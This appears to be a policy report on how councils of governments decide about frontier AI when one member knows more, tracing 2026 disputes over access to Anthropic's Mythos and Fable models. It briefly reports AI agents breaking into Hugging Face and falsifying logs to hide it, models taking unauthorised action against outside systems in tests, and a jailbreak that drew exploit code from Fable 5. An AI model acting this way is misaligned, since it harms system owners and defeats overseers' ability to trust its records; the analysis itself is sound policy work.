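# Collective decisions about a powerful AI system when one member knows more than the rest

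## What it means for one member to know more than the others

Governments and regulators increasingly have to make joint decisions about AI systems that most of them have had no chance to examine. These systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They write software, answer expert questions and, when set up as agents, carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Whether one of these models is safe to release or leave running matters to many countries, but only the company that built it, and sometimes that company's government, has the evidence. Economists call this asymmetric information.

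A council here is any body of states or organisations that must reach a common decision. The term is broader than "multilateral institution". Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, follows the political scientist John Ruggie in reserving multilateralism for three or more states that coordinate under shared general principles, whereas a council can be two rival powers or a group of central bankers. The informed member knows something decisive about the system that the others cannot observe. The host state has jurisdiction over the developer, so its laws could in principle compel the company to hand over records. The host state is often the informed member, but a government that has never asked its own companies the right questions may know little more than its neighbours. Private information is information that the decision depends on and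 that only one party has.

Several councils already face this problem. The UN Security Council's fifteen members first met formally on AI in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). In September 2026 the Council heard the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face describe the dangers of powerful AI systems. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In April 2026 it was collecting what they knew about the risks of Anthropic's new Mythos model to inform other regulators, Claims Journal (2026) reported. The G7, whose common texts on AI Natorski examines along with those of other forums, is a group of seven rich democracies, one of which hosts most of the leading developers. The AI security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and cooperate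 through an international network. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, they are almost the only outsiders able to verify a company's results, so an institute that gets access to a model first knows more than its peers. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In that council of two, each side knows more about its own companies' systems.

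### Before the public hears of a model

The gap in knowledge opens early, when a developer has trained a model and runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give the model a set of software flaws inside a closed network and count how many it exploits. The developer may then grant some outsiders pre-release access, which lets them test the model before customers can buy it. Access in general means being able to run or inspect a system oneself, rather than hearing about it from someone who has.

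Meanwhile, the developer may already be using the model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The system performs real tasks there, where no customer can observe its behaviour. It may also differ from the eventual product. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and they can give an internal system permissions that customers' copies would not have, such as writing to the company's own code or launching the training of further models. A council that tests the public version may therefore have tested a more restricted system than the one the developer uses.

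### How knowledge thins out on its way to the council

If the developer's knowledge spreads at all, it reaches the host government first, then that government's allies, and finally its rivals, with some of it lost at each step.

More information is lost between developer and host government than most people would guess. Regulators can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, outside research and press coverage, but an internal system generates none of these. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or what companies use them for. The laws they examined in January 2026 narrow the gap only a little. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and to file confidential summaries of risk, but not to share the underlying evaluation data. A proposed federal act would let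 officials demand a model's code and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but only if they already knew which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper call this circular, since oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. By contrast, inspectors in the American nuclear industry work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Chatham House adds that governments lack the computing power, technical staff and legal authority to evaluate the models themselves, so they rely on what companies report or voluntarily let them examine.

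Allies receive whatever the host government chooses to share, and a government can easily share a conclusion while withholding the supporting material. Sometimes a developer briefs a council directly, without going through its government. Business Today (2026) reported plans for Anthropic to brief the FSB in this way.

Knowledge passes through at least two more filters before it reaches a rival, because a company first judges what is reportable and an official then judges what is serious enough to pass on. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, pointed out that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)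 records that the White House's announcement of the channel referred to "SI incidents" (for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI), while the Chinese State Council's referred to "AI incidents". According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also named sharing "best practices" for testing advanced models as an aim of the dialogue. This would be useful, but a rival could learn how the other side tests its models without learning the results.

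This order usually holds, but not always. An ally's security institute with pre-release access can know a model better than the host government does, and the victim of an attack may know about it before any official.

### What the informed member may know

"Knowing more about a system" can refer to quite different kinds of knowledge, and a council that gains one kind can still lack the others.

The most basic thing one member may know that the others don't is that the system exists. Members who don't know about a system can't put it on the council's agenda. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* lists three models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that their makers appear to have used internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies may have strong reasons to keep their most advanced future systems in-house permanently.

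One member can also know more about what the system can do. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), publicly asked how far the model would be able to find weaknesses in other systems that attackers could exploit. He knew the model existed but not the extent of this ability, which was what mattered to banks. In June, the FSB's full membership still said only that such models "may sharply increase cyber risks" (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

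How a system fails is separate from how capable it is. Two models may be equally good at breaking into networks while only one does it without instructions. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute led to advanced models taking unauthorised action against outside systems. The public learns that this happened, but the people who ran the tests are better placed to know what instructions the model had, which barrier it got past and how often it stayed within bounds. Whether a repair is likely to work depends on those details.

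Knowledge of an incident, meaning harm or near harm that has already occurred, tends to be split among several parties. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face could see what had happened to its own machines, while OpenAI was better placed to know what the agents had been doing beforehand. According to the Reuters report that VOA cites, the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so even the best-placed party may have inaccurate records. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A third country that relies on similar software would want to know about both cases, especially whether the same weakness was behind them.

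The owner's intentions are the hardest thing for the other members to learn. *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Security Council that his company "will slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that each technology it releases is safe. The other members cannot tell from the model itself whether the company will keep that promise, and intentions can change soon after an inspection ends. A newcomer with access to the model can measure its capabilities and look for failures, but will learn rather little about past incidents and almost nothing about the owner's plans.

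### Three things that look like private information

Councils disagree about AI for many reasons, and more disclosure helps with only some of them. A useful check is to ask whether the disagreement would end if the informed member opened all its files.

Sometimes no member knows the answer. Chatham House notes that interpretability, the study of a model's internals to explain its behavior, is still an evolving field. A developer may truly not know how its model will act in a situation that no test has covered. Everyone shares this uncertainty, and the remedies are research and caution. In practice, shared uncertainty and private knowledge mix, because a developer who knows that its own safety tests were inconclusive has private information about how large the shared uncertainty is.

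Giving every member the same information would not settle a disagreement over values either. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that in the Security Council's September debate, the United States opposed a global regulatory body, France called for an international framework, Britain's foreign secretary said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and China asked for stronger regulatory frameworks. These governments had heard the same witnesses. They differ over who should hold authority and how much risk is worth running, and seeing the full test results would probably not resolve most of that difference. A member can also disguise a disagreement over values as one over facts, or the reverse. For example, a government may say "If you had seen what we have seen, you would agree" when its real objection is to the rules.

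Unequal power to use a system is the easiest of the three to mistake for unequal knowledge, because the same companies and countries tend to have both. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on others. Both concerns would remain even if every government had read every test report. Conversely, a paying customer can have full use of a model without knowing how the developer's internal version behaves.

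### A council of five

In an invented case, five members, A to E, must decide whether to allow or suspend a system. A hosts the system, has examined it and knows whether it is seriously dangerous. A wants to allow it either way. The other four have not examined it. Each puts the chance of serious danger at 60% and will allow the system only if that chance is 50% or less, so without more information all four want to suspend it.

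The case makes A look better informed than a real member would be, because it gives A both the developer's knowledge and the host government's seat. This leaves out the step where the most information is lost, when the developer informs the government. The case also treats the four outsiders as identical, though members of a real council would differ.

The 50% line contains a value judgement, namely that allowing a dangerous system would be exactly as bad as suspending a safe one. Write *p* for the chance of danger, *L* for the loss from allowing a dangerous system and *G* for the loss from suspending a safe one. A member should allow the system when *p* × *L* is no greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*, which works out as

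*p* ≤ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

A member who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would set the threshold at a probability of 50%. One who thinks the first mistake is nine times worse than the second would set it at 10%. The threshold therefore depends on the member's values, while evidence changes the probability they compare with it.

How much evidence changes a member's belief depends on how much better it fits one possibility than the other. For example, a hundred systems might all look alike to member B, though sixty are dangerous and forty are safe. Nine in ten of the safe systems would pass an independent test, as would three in ten of the dangerous ones.

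| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Safe | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

If the system passes, B knows it is one of the 54 in the first column, of which 18 are dangerous. The chance of danger falls to 18/54, or about 33%, and B will allow the system. If the system fails, the chance rises to 42/46, or about 91%.

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, is a quicker way to do the same sum. A 60% chance of danger is odds of 3 to 2. A dangerous system is one third as likely to pass as a safe one (30% against 90%), so a pass multiplies the odds by one third, making them 1 to 2, or 33% as before. By the same rule, a favourable result must be at least one and a half times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one to bring odds of 3 to 2 down to even. A pass on the test in the table is three times as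 likely from a safe system, which is more than enough. To reach the cautious member's 10% line, a result would have to be 13.5 times as likely from a safe system, so the same pass would fall far short.

Before the test, B has a 54% chance of ending at 33% and a 46% chance of ending at 91%. The weighted average is 60%, which is where B began. For any test that B understands correctly, the average equals B's starting probability. A pass can reassure B only because a fail was possible. If A would make the same report whatever it had found, the report multiplies the odds by one and leaves all four members at 60%.

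## Who was allowed to examine Mythos in 2026

Anthropic and the US government had more choices than the invented member A, which only had to decide whether to report what it knew. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, some governments heard a description of it, some saw results, and a few ran it themselves. These differences in access lasted for months.

Telling a government about a model means giving it a conclusion, for example that the model can find flaws in any web browser. Showing it results means handing over some of the material behind the conclusion, and the holder chooses which part. Letting it test means that its own staff run the model on questions they picked. Telling and showing provide information, but only testing counts as access. In the example of the hundred systems, a member that is told the result hears "pass", and a member that is shown results reads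 the score sheet. A member that runs the test also knows that it would have seen a failure if there had been one.

On 7 April, Anthropic publicly claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company described three that the software's maintainers had already repaired. One was a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Outsiders could confirm that these bugs were real, but not how often the model succeeded or whether it had worked almost entirely without human help, as Anthropic claimed. For many flaws still awaiting repair, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that lets readers check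 later that nobody has altered the details.

### April and May: briefings for some, questions from the rest

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market and gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were meant to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. Many of the partners had been using the model for weeks when the public learned of it.

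Anthropic says it also briefed senior US officials before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) names two of the bodies briefed: CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. The briefings covered the model's uses in both attack and defence. By late May the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, was using the model, as Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* reported.

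Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* records government briefings in Britain and the United States at the launch. Anthropic also let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

The European Union received information about Mythos but not access to it. On 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, who directs the European Commission's AI Office, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also quotes her as saying that "in our analysis of the model" her office had seen significant capabilities, so her staff had evidently analysed the model without being able to run it. Three weeks later, a Commission spokesman said that the company had supplied "extensive information" on the risks. The Bloomberg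 article in the Miami Herald adds that any final decision on EU access would probably need Washington's approval.

The EU had to make practical decisions in those weeks, such as how urgently banks, hospitals and utilities should look for flaws and whether existing rules were enough. At the same hearing, Hans de Vries, a former management board member of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said that the new models were not "doomsday" for security. He pointed out that companies were already finding and repairing flaws with weaker models. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, urged member states to get on with the cybersecurity laws they had already agreed. Both may have been right, but nobody at the hearing could compare Mythos with the weaker models on European systems, which would have shown how much the advice left uncovered. LaCasse also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, offered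 the Commission access to its own new model that month, which would at least have given Brussels a comparable system to learn from.

The FSB had a similar problem. Anthropic was due to brief it on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the global financial system, after a push from the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, according to City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos*, which drew on a Financial Times report in May. The timing mattered because the FSB was about to publish draft guidance on how financial firms should adopt AI. It remains unclear whether the briefing took place, or whether Anthropic would have shown test results or only described them. In either case, the FSB would have received only information about the model, while JPMorganChase, which many of the FSB's members have reason to worry about, had the model itself.

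Even the organisations with access could not at first share their findings freely. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that Anthropic revised its confidentiality policy to let partners pass findings to other firms' security teams, regulators and the public. The programme had around 50 companies at the time. Before the change, a regulator could supervise a bank that used Mythos without hearing what the bank had found with it.

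Both Anthropic and the US government restricted access to Mythos. In May the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give the system to several dozen more organisations, citing security, though City AM describes this as a request that Anthropic agreed to. Either way, the government was deciding which outsiders could examine Mythos some weeks before it had published any procedure for doing so.

### The executive order of 2 June

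At the start of June, access seemed about to widen. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The next day, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, after what its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. ENISA's access was still only an offer. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source close to the talks who said the two sides had yet to agree on secure arrangements in Europe. They were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, so Washington did not cause all of the delay.

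On the same day as the expansion, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order lets officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not mention allied governments. The second was a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the US government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could then choose those partners together with the government. Nothing in this section of the order authorises mandatory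 licensing of new models.

The order's wording places the 30-day preview before even selected partners get the model, although press and policy summaries often describe it as a period before general release, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) does. An ally on the trusted list therefore waits for up to a month, and an ally off the list has no place in the process. If the 30 days ran up to general release, an allied institute could test the model alongside the Americans.

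The length of the preview looks more like the result of bargaining than an estimate of how long testing takes. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether 30 was just what the parties could agree on. She also contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act. The Act also gives the AI Office powers to demand documents and evaluate models, but it sets them out in a published law. Outsiders can therefore work out when the AI Office may ask for a model, whereas the American threshold is classified.

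A council that wants to act on the American process would therefore learn rather little from it. If the United States announces that a model is not a covered frontier model, the other members do not know what would have qualified it or how many models narrowly failed to qualify.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. A small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, and the public received Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards. In the weeks before, the US government, AISI and several private testers had helped the company look for ways around Fable's safeguards. This testing by two governments before release was about the best exchange of knowledge that year.

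Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order relied on export control law, which restricts sending sensitive technology abroad. The law also covers "deemed exports", where someone shows controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

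The directive briefly left Anthropic knowing less than the US government about why its own model was supposed to be dangerous, a reversal of the usual situation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic found and reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive.

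Anthropic published a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

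If these results are right, the Amazon finding should hardly have changed anyone's mind about whether the jailbreak opens up abilities that only Mythos has. Much weaker models find the same flaws, so Fable would have found them either way. By Bayes' rule, the finding multiplies the odds by roughly one.

One reason for caution is that Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wanted its product back on sale. Another is that a small gap in the safeguards can be a reason to look for larger ones, even if nothing dangerous has come through yet. Anthropic reports that CAISI, a government body, tested both the old and the improved safeguards and considered them extremely strong, but this is again the company's own account.

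The order affected every country with users of either model. Hospitals and banks abroad that used Fable 5 lost it overnight because of evidence their own governments had probably never seen, and foreign security teams lost a tool for defending themselves. According to RUSI, technology and security executives from inside and outside the United States signed a letter asking the administration to lift the controls and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process in future. Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent procedure set out in law.

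### Evian and the idea of trusted partners

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France while the directive was in force. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* records that they had a working lunch with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The lunch looks like a good occasion for a council to question an informed member, because the host state, the developers and several anxious allies were all there.

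According to RUSI, the meeting did not discuss the directive and produced nothing conclusive beyond general remarks on collaboration and regulation. Chatham House reports attempts around the G7 to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced systems. Such a scheme could help allies a good deal, but most of its value depends on what a trusted partner receives, which might be a confidential briefing, a set of results, a model with its safeguards on, or the version without safeguards that a serious evaluation of misuse would need. Hurel makes a related complaint about the executive order, where "trusted partner" is a political label that does not specify a level of access.

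A list of trusted countries also leaves all other countries without access. Chatham House expected talk of the scheme to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between the two groups. Such a gap could affect even the countries on the list, since banks and software suppliers outside the G7 connect to the same networks.

### The controls end and the waiting continues

Washington relaxed the directive in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. That same week, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 still needed an export licence, even for deemed exports. Fable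 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Lutnick did this after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW describes. In its own more detailed list of commitments, Anthropic promised "designated government partners" early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its staff working beside the government's evaluators. It also promised them quick notice of serious jailbreaks and offered computing power for government research. These promises are valuable to anyone who wants to know what a model can do, but Anthropic made all of them to the United States. The company said it hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination.

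Foreign organisations were still waiting for Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended, while Anthropic coordinated with the government on when to expand access to its foreign partners. On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that the offer to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Informal barriers like this are harder for a council to deal with than legal ones, because there is no document to contest and no expiry date.

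ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, five months after the first announcement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reached the agency in about a week. The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models had begun on 2 August, and the Commission had said in the spring that it would use them to obtain access if necessary. It is hard to say whether this sped up the agreement, because the Commission has not explained what led to it.

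ENISA's access was also limited. It may use the model only for defence, and the Commission confirmed that it did not have the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither side said publicly which safeguards were active on ENISA's copy. This matters because an agency that tests a model with all its safeguards on learns mostly how well the safeguards work, and could easily underestimate what a thief could do with the model. The Commission and ENISA are also building a secure platform for testing advanced models, due by the end of 2026, which should remove one of the practical objections to sharing them.

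The world's financial regulators, meanwhile, had made little progress. At the end of August Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meetings. According to the FSB's summary (2026), he warned that frontier AI may materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and could undermine market confidence across the whole system. He asked authorities to support the safe and responsible release of models worldwide. The summary names no model, gives no test results and does not mention a briefing from Anthropic. Bailey may well have known more than he put in the letter, but ministers deciding how much capital or staff to commit to the problem could not tell from his warning how large the risk was.

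### The White House asks to go first

In September the restrictions reached AISI, the foreign body that had tested most of these models. Politico reported on the 24th that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. Anthropic appeared to have complied already, because it had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI.

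A senior official gave Politico two reasons: the developers are American companies, and the government wants to secure American systems before partners see the model. He said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had allowed AISI to work on Fable 5 before its release in June.

The request mattered beyond Britain because many governments rely on what the few capable institutes publish. When AISI and CAISI both test a model before release, other countries get two measurements from bodies that answer to different governments. If AISI has to wait, the only government assessment at release comes from the host state. A developer can also change a model more easily before release. If AISI finds a problem a month later, fixing it may require withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

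### The American case and the allies' case

The simplest American argument for restricting access is the risk of misuse. A model that finds thousands of serious flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, and every new holder adds another set of staff, computers and passwords that someone could compromise. One security executive told Defense One that even with careful vetting the model might well reach the wrong hands. Allies can answer that the risk depends on the kind of access. A government institute that tests a model for a few weeks under supervision adds much less risk than a company with hundreds of users. Hurel lists long-established security practices that could reduce the risk further, such as time limits and giving each person only the access their task requires. I think this answer mostly succeeds against restrictions on AISI and ENISA, but it gives weaker support to demands that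 every European bank should have the model.

The proliferation argument concerns who will have such models later. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that China would weaponise models of this level once it had them, and that the government should help Anthropic prevent theft. Chatham House replies that restrictions will not fully stop such technology from spreading. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Supporters of the restrictions could still argue that a delay is worthwhile because it gives defenders time to repair their systems, but it helps only those who can use that time. ENISA, for example, spent the first three months of that period without the model.

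A shortage of computing power would be another reason for restraint. Large models need scarce chips, so a rollout to many new organisations could slow the model down for the agencies already using it. This is a much stronger reason to limit wide distribution than to limit testing, since one institute testing the model for a few weeks needs little capacity.

The wish to secure American systems first is understandable too, and allies benefit when an American company repairs software that they also use. But allies cannot see what else happens during the preview. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw must either have it repaired or keep it for its own use. An ally that runs the same software would like to know which the agency chose, but cannot work that out from the length of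 the wait.

The allies argue that they should be able to examine Mythos because the threat reaches their infrastructure whether or not they have the model. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, objects to the EU having to ask permission to examine a threat aimed at its own systems, and wants an AI Office that can evaluate offensive capabilities in-house. The best American reply is that defenders need the repairs more than the model, and that Glasswing partners can find flaws in common software on everyone's behalf. That reply holds for operating systems and browsers, but it is much weaker for software that a European bank or power company wrote for itself, because no American partner has a reason to search it.

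Allies also worry about relying on a supplier whose models can become unavailable overnight. Hurel expects the June cut-off to push governments towards building their own models or adopting Chinese ones that anyone can download. The US government can reply that publishing its threshold might help adversaries, and that security decisions sometimes have to be quick. Hurel accepts that some details must stay classified, but asks for a published procedure that tells allies what triggers a review and what a trusted partner can expect. The United States could publish this without giving up its preview. She also warns against treating early access as a prize, because tests before release often use simplified tasks and can miss how a model performs in a real operation.

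### October

On 6 October Anthropic announced a larger programme for security professionals, with three tiers that each include access to Mythos 5.1. Members of Project Glasswing are to move into one of these tiers. In principle, this should give ENISA access to the newer model, though the announcement does not mention the agency.

Five days later the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request about AISI, so American developers could again give the institute new models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. If the report is accurate, AISI is roughly back where it was in the spring. Developers may share a model with it, but no law requires them to, and the White House could make the same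 request again before the next release.

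## Why the informed member stays silent

The White House gave reasons for wanting to see new models before AISI did, but often a government or company that has examined a system says nothing. The rest of the council then has to guess whether it is hiding a danger, a trade secret or an informant. The motive matters because a council can do a lot about some motives for silence and almost nothing about others.

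### Five motives

A council can do more about the wish to protect sources than about any other motive for silence. Suppose member B has an informant in a laboratory on A's territory, who reports that a new model failed its safety tests. If B reads out the results, A can work out who had seen them. B does not mind the council acting on the information as long as A does not learn where it came from, and a body that can keep secrets can offer B that protection.

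A member may also stay silent to keep its lead, and this motive is harder to deal with. Test results show rivals what is achievable, and an account of how a developer fixed a failure can save them months. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, describe a similar problem in trade. When the European Union accused South Korea of unfairly supporting its shipbuilders, South Korea refused to hand over the firms' input costs, saying that competitors could use them. Outsiders could not tell whether this was the real reason or an excuse. A council can ask for less, for example by requesting evidence of what a model does but not the methods used to train it. It still cannot make a member stop caring about its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy, so this motive should grow stronger as competition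 increases.

A developer that reports a dangerous fault may lose the right to sell its product or face claims for damages. Whoever finds the next jailbreak will remember what happened to Fable 5 in June. Governments create much of this motive to stay silent, so they can remove much of it. Competition authorities already treat cartel members leniently if they confess early. A council that did the same would sometimes forgive a company that deserved a penalty, and its promise of leniency would not bind private claimants. Legal duties to notify discourage silence by penalizing it.

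A council can do little about a member's fear of attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. A state that expects such an attack has a strong reason to hide how close it is to superintelligence. A confidentiality rule does not help if the feared attacker sits on the council.

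Finally, a member may stay silent because the details could help attackers, as with the unrepaired flaws that Mythos had found. Such a member may not mind everyone knowing that the danger exists. This reason for silence also ends once software makers have repaired the flaw and users have installed the repair, so a council can agree on a date for disclosure. That doesn't work for a recipe for a dangerous pathogen, because no repair would make it safe to publish.

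Members usually have several of these motives at once, and some sound better than others. A company worried about lawsuits will probably say it is protecting the public from hackers.

### Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemma

In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Officials recognised that publishing the information would help other countries to stop and punish Pakistan, but they withheld it. Carnegie and Carson explain such cases as a trade-off between "incrimination benefits" and "adaptation costs". Incrimination benefits are what a state gains by exposing a violation or clearing itself of an accusation. Adaptation costs are the harm it suffers when others change their behaviour in response, for example by switching to a telephone line that it cannot intercept. After the United States published its evidence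 of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the CIA's director concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. A state faces a disclosure dilemma only if both the benefits and the costs are substantial.

Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why the compromise of publishing a conclusion without the sensitive details often fails. Other states need the details in order to act, since a peacekeeping mission cannot follow up a bare claim that someone broke a ceasefire. They also need the details to believe a claim from a government with a stake in the outcome. Telling only close allies doesn't solve the problem either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, yet need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

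Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organisation that takes in a state's sensitive material, has its experts check it against other sources, and gives members the conclusions without the details. The organisation needs good security and a reputation for unbiased technical work. The security need not be perfect, because the state will share once the benefit outweighs the remaining risk. One official told Carnegie and Carson that his organisation's members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but used those systems anyway.

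Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the argument on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They collected new data on the intelligence that states had given the agency and analysed the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

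The first finding is easier to accept than the second. Carnegie and Carson say that the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms politically possible, but the same upheaval could have led some governments to drop nuclear programmes for reasons other than the reforms. The files behind their replication data include documents from the CIA's public reading room and other open archives, so a disclosure that has stayed entirely secret would be missing, and that gap is hard to avoid.

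For AI, the larger difficulty is that the information may incriminate the member that holds it. Carnegie and Carson expect states to use the vault against rivals and to keep quiet about their own violations and those of their friends. In their terms, a state with evidence against itself faces no dilemma, because it gains nothing by sharing. The informed member of an AI council usually knows about a system built by its own companies. A vault would help if that member wanted to prove the system safe without exposing trade secrets, or if it had learned something about a rival's model. It would do little to get the member to disclose that its own companies' system had failed a safety test.

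Even with a vault that works perfectly, the informed member still influences what the organisation investigates by choosing which cases to supply with evidence, and other members rarely learn what it held back. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the agencies that supply it and the organisations that receive it, but considers sharing critical to verifying arms control.

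### Incentives to misrepresent

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two reasons why states go to war when both sides would do better with a settlement. One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is that they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

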